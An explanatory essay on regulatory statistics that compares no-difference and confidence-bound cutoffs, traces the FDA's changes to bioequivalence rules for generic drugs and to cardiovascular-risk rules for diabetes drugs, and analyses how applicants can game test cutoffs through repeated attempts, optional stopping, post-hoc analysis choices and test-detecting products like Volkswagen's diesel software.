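Regulators have been slow to switch from the NOAEL to benchmark modelling. *Scientific Opinion on waiving of the dog studies in the regulatory process* reports that the NOAEL is still the starting point pesticide regulators use most often, and that EU rules on pesticide data require it. COT recommends that benchmark modelling complement the NOAEL for now instead of replacing it, partly because current study designs don't always suit the modelling, in which case the NOAEL may be the only option. Regulators of generic drugs had to make a similar choice when deciding whether a copy matches the original.

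### What the confidence bound costs

The cutoff does the most harm to good products whose makers have little money for testing. A good alarm has a 44% chance of being rejected if its maker can afford 29 fires, but only a 3% chance if its maker can afford 89. A firm that can afford only 20 cannot sell its alarm, however good it is. To have a 95% chance of passing with 29 fires, an alarm would need a true failure rate of about 0.18%, far below the 10% limit. These rejections also hurt buyers, who cannot buy a good and perhaps cheaper alarm.

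The regulator can reduce this burden by accepting less confidence. At 80% confidence, an alarm passes if it detects 16 fires without a miss. The good alarm then passes 72% of the time, but the bad alarm's chance of passing rises from 5% to 19%.

The bound also leaves out everything known about a product before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand about contrast agents, which make organs show up on medical scans. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's rate.

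Winkler and colleagues start instead from a prior centred on the old agent's rate, with a 95% chance that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%. After 167 clean patients, that 95% bound falls to 0.11%. With a regulatory limit of 0.75%, a confidence-bound cutoff would require 398 clean patients, while a regulator who shared this prior and wanted 95% certainty would require none.

That would save a lot of testing, but only if the prior is right, and a clean result does little to correct a wrong one. Winkler and colleagues show that even priors meant to be neutral give very different answers when nothing has gone wrong. For the 167 patients, the upper limit that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below ranges from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on which "neutral" prior the analyst picks. A confidence bound needs no prior, so the regulator doesn't have to argue with the applicant about which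 one to use.

A confidence bound is also a poor estimate of the risk itself. Drug regulators use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make them look more common than they are. Eypasch and colleagues point out that a small series of operations has a higher upper bound than a large one, but that this doesn't make the operation more dangerous.

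Finally, the bound accounts only for sampling error, so it doesn't correct for poor coverage. An alarm that sounds in every flaming fire and never in a smouldering one would have an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate after 299 flaming fires, yet it would miss a third of fires in homes where a third of them smoulder.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the maker lights ten fires in each of ten rooms, a draught in one room may affect all ten of its fires. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ measures how strongly results within a group are correlated. With ρ = 0.1, the 100 fires provide about as much information as 53 independent ones, so a regulator who treats them as 100 independent trials will calculate a bound that is too low.

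A test also counts only the failures that someone notices. When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how many patients the investigators studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. The confidence bound gives an applicant a reason to run more trials, but not to make them harder or to look more carefully for harm.

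## What happened when drug regulators switched from one kind of rule to the other?

The FDA has switched kinds of rule in at least two areas, in opposite directions. For generic drugs, it replaced a no-difference cutoff and a power requirement with a confidence-bound cutoff. For the heart risks of diabetes drugs, it withdrew a confidence-bound cutoff and proposed requiring a minimum amount of patient exposure instead.

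### The old rule for generic drugs

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name drug. Instead of repeating the original clinical trials, its maker shows bioequivalence, meaning that the copy delivers about the same amount of the active ingredient to the blood at about the same speed. In the 1960s, there was no agreed way to check this. *Comparing Generic Drug Markets in Europe and the United States* describes a scandal in 1967, when some patients who had taken generic versions of the antibiotic chloramphenicol had none of it in their blood. The coating on some of the tablets had kept them from dissolving. In 1971, according to BEBAC, a consultancy on bioequivalence studies, the FDA found a maker of the heart drug digoxin mixing its ingredients by rolling a drum across the floor. Its tablets contained anywhere from 10% to 156% of the right amount of the drug.

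In the usual bioequivalence study, a few dozen healthy volunteers or fewer take both products on separate occasions, in random order. Researchers measure the drug in each volunteer's blood over time and compare total exposure and peak concentration for the two products. Each volunteer serves as their own control, which removes much of the variation between people.

The FDA's first statistical rule for these studies, later known as the power approach, dates from the early 1970s. It required a study to find no significant difference between the two products at the 5% level and to have an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a 20% difference. The first condition is a no-difference cutoff, which a noisy study meets more easily than a precise one. The second is a design rule that was supposed to keep out studies too weak to detect such a difference.

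A study of the epilepsy drug phenytoin, which BEBAC reports, shows what can happen without the second condition. Researchers compared three generics sold in Austria with the original. One delivered 47% more of the drug on average, a statistically significant difference, so it failed. Another delivered 34% more, but its results varied so much that the difference was not significant, and the researchers counted it as equivalent. Phenytoin levels in the blood rise out of proportion to the dose, so switching to that generic could have poisoned a patient.

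### How a better study could fail

Schuirmann (1987), a statistician at the FDA, examined the combined effect of the agency's two conditions in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*. The paper compared the power approach with a procedure whose null hypothesis is that the products are not equivalent. Under this procedure, the applicant must reject both the claim that the generic delivers too little of the drug and the claim that it delivers too much, each at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely within the limits, so the procedure is a confidence-bound cutoff with a bound on each side.

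In Schuirmann's example, 12 volunteers take part and the products count as equivalent if their true averages differ by less than 20 units. The standard error measures how far the observed difference is likely to stray from the true one, so a precise study has a small standard error. For a study of this size, the two rules are:

Power approach: |d| ≤ 2.23 × SE, and SE ≤ 6.44

Two one-sided tests: |d| + 1.81 × SE ≤ 20

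Here d is the observed difference and SE is its standard error. Estimated power falls to 80% when SE reaches 6.44. The table shows the largest observed difference that each rule allows.

| Standard error | Power approach | Two one-sided tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 18.2 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 16.4 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| 6 | 13.4 | 9.1 |
| 8 | No result passes | 5.5 |
| 12 | No result passes | No result passes |

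Suppose two studies both observe a difference of 10 units, one with a standard error of 6 and the other with a standard error of 2. The power approach passes the noisy study and fails the precise one. The two one-sided tests do the opposite, because the noisy study's 90% interval runs from about −1 to 21, which doesn't rule out a difference beyond the limit, while the precise study's interval runs from about 6 to 14, well within it.

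The power approach hurt makers of acceptable generics who ran precise studies. Suppose a generic truly differs from the original by 12 units, well within the limit, and is tested in 42 volunteers. With a standard error of 5, it has about a 35% chance of passing under the power approach and a 47% chance under the two one-sided tests. If more precise measurements halve the standard error, its chance falls to less than 1% under the power approach and rises to 93% under the two one-sided tests. An exact copy would have about a 95% chance under the power approach in either study, so its maker would gain nothing from the extra precision.

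The power approach also gave patients less protection than it seemed to. Some users thought it would pass a generic at the edge of the limits only 5% of the time, because the significance level was 5%. Others thought 20%, because the required power was 80%. Schuirmann found that the highest chance of passing such a generic depended on the size of the study. It was 6% with 12 volunteers, almost 10% with 42 and 12% with 102, and it approached 20% as studies grew. With the two one-sided tests, it never exceeded the 5% the regulator had chosen.

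Schuirmann concluded that the two one-sided tests were better than the power approach in most cases at the 5% level. The power approach passed more equivalent products only when it also passed products at the edge of the limits more than 5% of the time. If a regulator were willing to accept that higher risk, it could run the two one-sided tests at the same risk, and every equivalent product would be at least as likely to pass as under the power approach.

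The problem came mainly from the no-difference cutoff, not the power requirement. Even if the FDA had known every study's true power, the cutoff would still have allowed larger differences in noisier studies. The power requirement excluded studies with a standard error above 6.44, but a maker unsure of its product still did best with a study just precise enough to qualify.

### Why power calculated afterwards is a poor safeguard

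The FDA estimated power from the variation in the finished study, because nobody knows the true variation. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) criticises two calculations of this kind, which researchers use to argue that a non-significant result shows there is no effect.

In one version, researchers calculate the power to detect the difference that the study observed. This adds no information, because the p value already determines that power. In a simple one-sided test at the 5% level, a result that only just reaches significance has an observed power of 50%, and any weaker result has less. A non-significant result therefore can't have high observed power.

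The FDA used another version, which calculates the power to detect a fixed difference that would matter. This power doesn't depend on the p value alone, but it can still mislead. In an example from Hoenig and Heisey, a study observes a difference of 2 with a standard error of 1.0255. The result just misses significance, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The interval includes 4, so the data don't rule out a true difference that large. But the study had 97% power to detect a difference of 4, which makes a difference of that size seem unlikely. The power calculation doesn't use the observed difference, which was almost large enough to be significant.

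The same mistake can make stronger evidence of a difference look like stronger evidence of equivalence. If two studies of the same size have the same observed difference and neither result is significant, the one with less variation is closer to significance. It also has higher calculated power, which someone making this mistake would count as support for "no difference".

Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that power calculations made after a study are not automatically invalid, and that researchers are inconsistent when they distrust them but treat power calculated in advance as always desirable. Power calculated for a fixed difference describes how sensitive a study was, so a regulator could use it to check whether an applicant had followed a design rule. But it can't turn a non-significant result into proof of equivalence. A confidence interval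 describes both the study's sensitivity and its result.

Once the cutoff applies to the interval, the regulator doesn't need to calculate power after the study. BEBAC describes a company that plans a study of 40 volunteers with just over 80% power. The measurements vary more than expected, two volunteers drop out, and the generic delivers 92% as much of the drug as the original. The 90% interval runs from 80.4% to 105.3%, so the study passes under today's limits of 80% and 125%, although its power, recalculated from these results, is only 51%. The company was lucky to pass, but a generic at the edge of the limits still has no more than a 5% chance of passing. In its guidance, the World Health Organization says applicants don't need to calculate power after the study.

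### The 90% interval and its costs

According to BEBAC, the FDA backed the interval method at a hearing in 1986. It set out the method in *Statistical Procedures for Bioequivalence Studies Using a Standard Two-Treatment Crossover Design* (1992), which took effect on 1 July of that year. The guidance calls standard tests of the null hypothesis inappropriate for judging bioequivalence. Applicants should instead calculate a 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's average to the original's, for both total exposure and peak concentration, and each interval must lie within the limits. A 90% interval leaves 5% at each end, and a generic can't deliver both too much and too little on average, so the risk of wrongly passing it is at most 5%.

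When the FDA moved to analysing the logarithms of the measurements, which turn ratios into differences, it kept the lower limit at 80% and raised the upper limit from 120% to 125%. On that scale, 80% and 125% are equally far from 100%, since 1/0.8 = 1.25. Had it kept the old limits, a generic that delivered 98% as much of the drug as the original would have had a better chance of passing than an exact copy. BEBAC describes the 20% difference behind these limits as arbitrary. The limits don't allow a generic to deliver 20% less of the drug on average, because the whole interval has to fit within them and a generic with an observed ratio near 80% would fail.

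The new rule can pass a study that the old one would have failed. BEBAC applies several rules to one set of data from 12 volunteers, in which the generic delivers about 3% more than the original. The study fails under the power approach because its estimated power is only 46%. It also narrowly fails the interval method with limits of 80% to 120% on the original scale. It passes under the current rule, with an interval of 87.4% to 121.7%.

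The main burden falls on makers of drugs whose levels vary a lot from one occasion to the next. In Schuirmann's calculations, an exact copy has slightly less than a 25% chance of passing if the standard error is half the equivalence limit. BEBAC calculates that a generic with a true ratio of 95% needs 28 volunteers for an 80% chance of passing if the variation within each person is 25%, and 40 if it is 30%.

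Brown, Hwang and Munk (1997), in *An Unbiased Test for the Bioequivalence Problem*, constructed a test that passes more equivalent products at the same 5% risk. In some noisy studies it nearly doubles an exact copy's chance of passing, but the gain is negligible in studies that already give an exact copy a better than 80% chance.

One objection to their test is that it can accept a result however noisy the study was. Schuirmann had criticised an earlier test for the same reason, arguing that an inadequate study should have no chance of showing equivalence. Brown and colleagues found no fundamental reason to rule such results out, but they still offered a truncated version, under which adding noise without changing the observed difference could not turn a failure into a pass. That version would keep the property that matters most when the applicant runs the test. According to BEBAC, no regulator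 has adopted any of the alternatives.

### Heart risk in diabetes drugs

In July 2008, after concerns that some diabetes drugs raised the risk of heart disease, the FDA convened a committee of outside advisers. That December, it issued the guidance that set the limit of 1.8 for the upper end of the risk ratio's confidence interval.

The number of heart attacks, strokes and similar events in a trial largely determines how narrow that interval is. If the trial has two equal groups and the drug has no effect on risk, the number of events needed for a 90% chance of meeting an upper limit of R is about:

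E = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln R)²

For a limit of 1.8, this gives 122 events. If 2% of patients have an event each year, the trial needs about 6,100 patient-years, where one patient-year is one patient followed for one year. A tighter limit of 1.3 would require 611 events, or more than 30,000 patient-years.

Companies completed many such trials. According to FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), the draft guidance that replaced the 2008 recommendations, none had found a higher risk of ischaemic events, which result from reduced blood flow. Some found that the drug lowered the risk of cardiovascular events.

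Trials run under a rule meant to exclude harm could reveal these benefits because a larger trial narrows the confidence interval at both ends. If a drug reduces risk by 15%, a trial with 122 events has about a 14% chance of showing a significant reduction, while one with 611 events has about a 52% chance. The benefits were found because the randomised trials were large, and the 1.8 limit alone would not have required trials large enough to detect a modest benefit reliably.

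In October 2018, the FDA asked its advisers whether the recommendations were still appropriate. The advisers wanted sufficient safety data before approval and continued attention to heart risks, including those that clogged arteries don't cause. They also wanted studies after approval to follow up warning signs from a drug's own trials instead of a uniform requirement. In March 2020, the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed these minimums for patients taking the new drug:

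| What the draft counts | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Total exposure in phase 3 trials, the large trials before approval | 4,000 patient-years |
| Patients treated for at least one year | 1,500 |
| Patients treated for at least two years | 500 |
| Patients with moderate or severe chronic kidney disease | 500 |
| Patients with established cardiovascular disease | 600 |
| Patients older than 65 | 600 |

One patient can count towards several rows, but companies should aim for at least 1,200 patients who have kidney disease, have cardiovascular disease or are older than 65. The FDA also asked for comments on whether the number of patients or the total exposure mattered more. The same 4,000 patient-years could come from 4,000 people treated for a year or 8,000 treated for six months. The one-year and two-year minimums account for only about 2,000 of the 4,000 patient-years, so the rest could come from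 short treatment.

As of May 2026, the FDA's website still labelled the document a draft, not for implementation. The agency had withdrawn the cutoff more than six years earlier but had not finalised its replacement. Both documents make recommendations, and a company may propose another approach.

### What the exposure minimum can detect

The 4,000 patient-years are well suited to detecting a rare harm that almost never occurs without the drug. If the harm occurs once in every 1,333 patient-years, the trials have about a 95% chance of including at least one case. The 500 patients treated for two years would give a similar chance of including a case of a delayed harm that affects one patient in 167.

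Heart attacks are harder to judge, because people with diabetes have them anyway. The regulator has to compare treated patients with a control group, and the chance of detecting a difference depends on how many events occur. Suppose a drug raises the risk by half, and the treated and control groups each have 4,000 patient-years. If 2% of control patients have an event each year, the trials have about an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the conventional 5% significance level. If 0.5% do, the chance is about 29%. Requiring 600 patients with cardiovascular disease should raise the number of events, but the draft sets no minimum number that applies to every drug.

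If a particular concern arises, the FDA can still ask a company to record enough events to exclude a meaningful degree of risk, and it expects to settle this before phase 3 begins. In the draft, the FDA also asks companies to collect reports of cardiovascular events rigorously and have reviewers adjudicate them, checking whether each event meets the definition. For drugs that raise no particular concern, the exposure minimum replaces a precise answer about one kind of harm with a broader search for harms, including among older patients and patients with kidney disease.

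The FDA's main reason was that the completed trials had found no increase in ischaemic risk. Those results raised the prior probability that a new diabetes drug is safe for the heart, so a regulator that requires a set probability of safety could reasonably ask for less evidence. That inference is weaker for a drug that works in a new way. The good results may also be partly due to the old rule, since a company that suspected a heart risk had a reason to drop the drug before paying for a trial that might confirm it. Neither the draft nor the notice announcing it mentions the cost of the trials.

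### How far the two cases generalise

The FDA dropped the power approach because it could fail a precise study and pass a noisier one with the same result. The 1.8 limit did not have this flaw. The FDA dropped it because it no longer thought every new drug needed that test.

The amount of data needed for a precise result also differed. A generic's maker can often narrow the interval enough with a few dozen healthy volunteers, because each one gives a direct comparison between the two products. A diabetes drug's maker needs thousands of patient-years, because most patients have no event and contribute little to the comparison. The regulator also knows in advance what could be wrong with a generic, whereas a new drug might cause harms that nobody has thought to set a limit for. Requiring a minimum amount of patient exposure gives such harms a chance to appear.

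Any regulator that passes products for showing no significant difference will favor noisier studies, even if it also requires a minimum level of power. This follows from the formulas, so it should hold for other agencies and products as well as for generic drugs. However, Schuirmann's comparison doesn't show how many unsuitable generics the old rule let through, and the 1992 guidance changed the scale of measurement as well as the test.

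The diabetes decision is harder to apply elsewhere because it followed a series of large trials that found no increase in ischaemic risk, and a regulator facing a new kind of product has no such record. The FDA did not give up confidence-bound cutoffs in general, since its rules for Covid-19 vaccines, also from 2020, included one.

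## How do applicants get past a cutoff on results?

A confidence-bound cutoff removes the reward for running a noisy test, but a bad product can still pass by luck up to about 5% of the time. An applicant can profit from that chance when an attempt costs little, and can raise it by trying repeatedly or by choosing how to analyse the data after seeing them. An applicant can also pass without luck by building a product that behaves better under test than in use.

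### Cheap attempts

As noted earlier, a company can profit from submitting a drug it knows is useless if the chance of passing by luck is high enough. With α for that chance, c for the cost of the trial and b for the benefit of approval, the company stays out only if:

α < c / b

In *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) treats this condition as the purpose of a significance test. The regulator commits to a cutoff, then the company, which knows how good its drug is, decides whether to pay for a trial. If the regulator sets α below c/b, companies with useless drugs never apply, so the regulator doesn't need data to catch them.

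This would explain why conventional statistics first caps the risk of a false positive and only then tries to make false negatives rare. In an earlier draft, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), Tetenov argues that bad ideas are almost unlimited while good ones are scarce, so a regulator who lets bad ideas make money will face a flood of them. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* cites an estimate that companies abandon 30,000 candidate drugs for every one they submit to a phase III trial.

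An example in that paper shows how a small change in the cutoff can sharply increase the number of applicants. A trial costs 1 and approval brings 100, so c/b is 1%. One company in 100 has a promising drug, with an 80% chance of working, and the others know theirs are useless. If the cutoff lets through slightly fewer than 1% of useless drugs, only the promising companies run trials, and about 3% of approved drugs are useless. If it lets through slightly more than 1%, every company applies, and about 93% of approved drugs are useless.

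The deterrent cutoff therefore depends on the trial's cost and the drug's profit. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, estimates it at 14.9% for an average drug, dividing an average phase III cost of $119.2 million by an average profit of $802 million. Drugs in the top tenth by sales sell 5.5 times as much as the average drug, which lowers the cutoff to 2.7%. Tetenov had no data on individual drugs, and the profit figure is the average cost of developing an approved drug, which earlier research had found roughly equal to the average profit.

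Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, calculate what a company could expect to earn by submitting a placebo to the FDA under three simplified approval rules. They assume a total phase III cost of $50 million, near the low end of published estimates, because a company knowingly testing a placebo would choose small, cheap trials.

| Approval rule | Chance that a placebo passes | Expected profit, $1 billion prize | Expected profit, $10 billion prize | Expected profit, $100 billion prize |
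|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both significant at 5% | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial, significant at 1% | 0.5% | −$45 million | About zero | $450 million |
| Two trials, at least one significant at 5% | 4.9% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after two trials, only one of which had a significant result.

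These calculations assume that a useless drug earns the full prize once the regulator approves it. In practice, insurers may refuse to pay for it, patients may sue, and the company's reputation may suffer. The Cancer Letter, a newsletter on cancer research and policy, published a reviewer's objections to a similar calculation about cancer drugs. One was that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a two-sided test by luck, not 5%, but Bates and colleagues already allow for this. The reviewer also noted that companies almost never start a phase III trial of a completely new drug without running a phase II trial first. This adds to the cost of bluffing, but the company still has to compare that cost with the prize.

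### A minimum sample as an entry fee

The company in these models runs a trial of fixed size. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) instead let the company choose the number of subjects, between a minimum and a maximum. The company must then show that its drug helps more people than a known baseline.

A company whose drug is worse than the baseline always chooses the smallest trial allowed. Suppose the baseline treatment helps 50% of patients and the new drug helps 45%. At the 5% level, the drug has about a 1.4% chance of passing with 30 subjects and a 0.4% chance with 100, because a worse drug is less likely to look better by chance in a larger trial. A drug exactly as good as the baseline passes 5% of the time whatever the size of the trial, so extra subjects only cost its maker money.

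The minimum sample therefore discourages companies from testing useless drugs by raising the cost of a trial. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing and approval is worth $1 billion, the average payoff from testing it is $50 million. If each subject costs $100,000 and there are no other costs, a company that runs a trial with 50 subjects spends $5 million and makes an average profit of $45 million. With a minimum of 500 subjects, it spends $50 million and breaks even on average. If only 2.5% of useless drugs pass, as in the usual two-sided test, a minimum of 250 subjects is enough to remove the profit.

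The regulator can also hold the minimum sample fixed and tighten the cutoff. Hossain and colleagues define a critical significance level, below which no company with a drug worse than the baseline applies. For a drug exactly at the baseline, the formula is:

critical level = (fixed cost + cost per subject × minimum sample) / revenue

This is Tetenov's ratio with the cost of the trial written out. Doubling that cost deters bluffing as much as halving the cutoff does. With a $10 billion prize, deterring bluffing would take either 5,000 subjects at the 5% level or 500 subjects at the 0.5% level.

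A regulator never gains by setting the cutoff below the critical level, since companies with bad drugs already don't apply and a stricter cutoff only hurts good drugs. Some good drugs never reach the regulator. With a $50 million trial and an 80% chance of passing, a drug that would earn $60 million loses money on average, so its maker won't apply. The regulator's records omit these drugs and can therefore be misleading. Hossain and colleagues show that loosening the cutoff can raise the failure rate among the effective drugs that companies submit, because makers of slightly effective drugs start to apply. Tetenov notes that the US Orphan Drug Act addresses a similar problem by lowering trial costs and raising rewards for drugs that treat rare conditions.

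Hossain and colleagues also estimate the critical level for real drugs. They conclude that the usual 5% level is about right for a drug with median revenue in each of three classes. For a cancer drug that earns $5 billion, they estimate that the critical level is between 10% and 20%.

The data behind these estimates are rough. The paper gives $1.6 billion as the median revenue of cancer drugs over four years, but it has only limited data on their lifetime revenue, which it suggests could be around $10–15 billion. The text puts the cost per subject at about $128,000 for cancer drugs and $136,000 for heart drugs, but the table reverses the two figures.

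Which fixed costs are counted matters more. The $648 million for a cancer drug includes research and development, much of which the company has already spent when it decides whether to run the final trial. For a drug that earns $13 billion and must be tested on at least 500 subjects, the critical level is about 5.5% if all the fixed costs count, but about 0.5% if the company has only the payments for the subjects left to make. In the second case, a company that already has an ineffective drug would expect a large profit from testing it under the 5% cutoff. Hossain and colleagues reply that an ineffective drug rarely earns blockbuster revenue, because doctors and safety monitoring would usually expose it. That is probably true of drugs, but a regulator of other products would need to check whether it is true of them.

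An entry fee can deter bluffing even if the test provides no information. In his 2014 draft, Tetenov describes a regulator who ignores the data and approves any product whose maker spends exactly what a useless product would earn. If better products earn more, only their makers profit after paying the fee. With a minimum sample, the money also buys evidence, but the requirement deters nobody when each test costs almost nothing, which may be a problem for some tests of AI models.

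### Repeated attempts

A company that fails once can try again. If a useless product passes each independent attempt with probability α, its chance of passing at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

| Attempts | 5% cutoff | 2.5% cutoff | 1% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% | 18% |

A useless product tested five times at a 5% cutoff has almost a one in four chance of passing at least once. With a 1% cutoff, that chance is about 5%, which is what the regulator intended for a single test.

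Tetenov points out that if one attempt isn't profitable for a bad product, many attempts aren't either. With a 5% cutoff, a $1 billion prize and trials that cost $50 million each, five trials of a bad product bring in $226 million on average and cost $250 million. The maker of a good product that failed by chance may still find it worthwhile to try again, which the regulator would want.

This depends on every attempt costing as much as the first. Suppose $40 million of the $50 million pays for things the company can reuse, such as contracts with hospitals and a supply of the drug. A single trial still breaks even, but five trials cost $90 million and yield an average profit of $136 million. To deter a second attempt, the regulator has to compare the prize with the cost of one more attempt, $10 million, which requires a cutoff of 1%.

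McCloskey and Michaillat, in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, apply a similar approach to research. They calculate stricter significance cutoffs that allow for researchers' efforts to reach significance, so that false positives occur at the intended rate once researchers have adjusted to the new cutoffs.

A very strict cutoff does less harm to good products when their makers can cheaply repeat the test. Suppose that a set of 100 test fires costs $1,000, approval is worth $1 million to the alarm maker, and the regulator wants to deter makers of alarms that fail in 10% of fires. The cutoff must pass such an alarm less than 0.1% of the time, which means allowing at most one failure in 100 fires instead of four. A good alarm, which fails in 2% of fires, now passes only 40% of the time instead of 95%, but its maker can repeat the test and will pass after two or three attempts on average.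 The maker of the bad alarm would get back only about $320 on average from each $1,000 set, so it gives up.

But the regulator must know what another attempt costs, and applicants have a reason to overstate it. If the maker can run a set for $100, the bad alarm is profitable again.

A reporting rule doesn't require the regulator to know the cost. In the earlier gaming example, the maker of the 15% alarm had about a 41% chance of approval if it submitted the best of five sets. If it had to report all five and the regulator applied the 10% cutoff to the 500 fires together, the chance would be less than 0.1%.

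### Stopping at the right moment

A company can also get past the cutoff by checking the results as they arrive and stopping when they look good. If a drug does nothing and the company checks the results at five evenly spaced points, using a 5% significance cutoff each time, at least one check gives a significant result about 14% of the time. This is less than the 23% for five separate trials, because each check reuses the earlier data.

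Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, design rewards that make bluffing unprofitable no matter when a company stops. The method uses a running score of the evidence. Suppose patients take part in pairs, one on the drug and one on a placebo, and a useless drug does better in half of the pairs. The score starts at 1, and the regulator multiplies it by 1.2 when the drug does better and by 0.8 when the placebo does. For a useless drug, these changes average out, so the expected score is 1 whenever the company stops. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a useless drug's score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A drug that does better in 70% of pairs typically reaches 20 after about 50 pairs.

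The regulator can offer rewards for reaching different levels of the score. If the drug is useless, a reward of r for reaching level a is worth at most r/a on average, so an applicant can't expect to profit from testing it if these amounts add up to no more than the entry cost. With an entry cost of $50 million, the regulator could offer a licence worth $500 million at a score of 20 and an extension worth $2.5 billion at a score of 100. For a useless drug, each is worth at most $25 million on average, for a total of at most $50 million.

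Bates and colleagues proposed a single-trial version in which stronger evidence earns a more valuable licence. They found that a company allowed to choose among all such contracts would pick an all-or-nothing licence based on an ordinary significance test at level c/b. The sliding scale is more useful when evidence accumulates over time, because a company can start selling to part of the market early.

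Both versions assume that a regulator can limit what a company earns, which drug regulators in the United States don't do directly. The running score also has to cover all the data. If a company could secretly abandon a bad trial and start again with a fresh score, the protection would fail unless the company had to pay the full entry cost each time.

### Choosing the analysis afterwards

An applicant can get many chances to pass from a single set of data. A drug company can measure several outcomes, look at different groups of patients, change the date on which it compares them, or leave out patients who broke the rules of the trial. If it tries five independent analyses at the 5% level and reports the best, a useless drug has a 23% chance of passing, the same as with five trials. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the true figure is lower, but the extra analyses cost almost nothing.

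Suppose a smoke alarm stays silent in 12 of 100 test fires, and the cutoff allows at most 10%. The maker finds that there was a draught during 40 of the fires, including five in which the alarm stayed silent, and argues that those five don't count. That leaves 7 silences in 95 fires, or 7.4%, which passes. If the maker had written a rule in advance to exclude draughty fires, it would have had to exclude all 40, leaving 7 silences in 60, or 11.7%, which fails.

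The evidence is mixed on how common this is in drug trials. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, studied the main outcomes of phase II and phase III trials reported to ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest trial registry. If companies often turned near misses into passes, results should pile up just past the 5% significance threshold. They found no such bunching in general, but the number of phase III results from small industry sponsors jumped at the threshold.

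Adda and colleagues also found a larger share of significant results in phase III than in phase II. Some of this is harmless, since companies tend to continue with drugs that did well in earlier trials. When they linked the trials across phases, this selection explained almost all of the excess for large companies but only part of it for small ones. The unexplained part is consistent with small companies withholding disappointing results or adjusting their analyses, but the distribution of results can't show which. The data also come from a registry, so they don't show what companies would report if nobody asked them to register their trials.

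Whether a stricter cutoff can help depends on what extra analyses cost. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, by Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, extends Tetenov's argument to trials that test several claims. Suppose a trial costs c and tests k claims, each worth b if it passes. A useless product then earns kαb on average, so the regulator needs α below c/(kb) to make the trial lose money. This is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of claims. If each claim instead adds its own cost of c, the trial costs kc, the k cancels out, and no correction is needed. Most trials fall between these extremes.

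The correction requires the regulator to know how many claims the company tried, and a company that picks its claim after seeing the results hides that number. The regulator can prevent this by making the company register its main outcome, exclusions and method of analysis before it has any data. The company can still explore the data afterwards, but it needs a new trial to confirm anything it finds.

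### Products that behave differently under test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. The software turned on the full emissions controls only during a test. On the road, some cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the discrepancy by driving cars with portable measuring equipment on board.

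A larger sample wouldn't have helped, because every official test would have been misleading in the same way. Volkswagen's results were precise and repeatable, but they came from an operating state that the cars rarely entered on the road.

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, ask what test a regulator should use if applicants can secretly fake a better score at a cost. Their answer includes a pass mark above the regulator's real standard. Suppose the regulator wants to approve products with a true quality of at least 50 out of 100. Faking costs $1 million per point, and approval is worth $20 million to the applicant. With a pass mark of 50, every product from 30 upwards gets through, because applicants will pay to fake up to 20 points. With a pass mark of 70, only products of at least 50 get through, though those below 70 have to fake the difference.

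This stops working when faking is cheap relative to the value of approval. If approval is worth $60 million, the pass mark would have to be 110, which is off the scale. With a pass mark of 100, products with a quality of 40 to 50 can still pass by faking. The second part of the solution is to give these products a small chance of approval if they don't fake. A product with a quality of 45 would spend $55 million to reach 100 and gain $5 million, so it would do better not to fake if its honest score gave it slightly more than an 8.3% chance of approval. If the chance rises from zero at 40 to about 17% at 50, about 8% of the products in this range are approved instead of all of them.

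A car regulator is unlikely to approve vehicles by lottery, or to set a limit that honest manufacturers could meet only by cheating. Faking a large improvement may also cost no more than faking a small one. Once Volkswagen had written its software, using it in another car cost almost nothing. Regulators can make faking harder by keeping test conditions unpredictable, buying products from shops instead of accepting samples from the maker, and measuring performance in ordinary use. These are all rules about how to run the test. Perez-Richet and Skreta also find that a regulator who can detect falsification can design a better test.

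### What a stricter cutoff can block

| Route | Does a stricter cutoff block it? | Design or reporting rule that does |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap attempts | Yes, if the chance of a lucky pass is below the cost divided by the prize | Minimum sample |
| Repeated attempts | Only if each new attempt has a real cost that the regulator knows | Report every run |
| Choosing the analysis afterwards | Rarely, since another analysis costs almost nothing | Register the analysis before collecting data |
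| Different behaviour under test | Only if faking a higher score costs more | Unpredictable conditions and checks in ordinary use |

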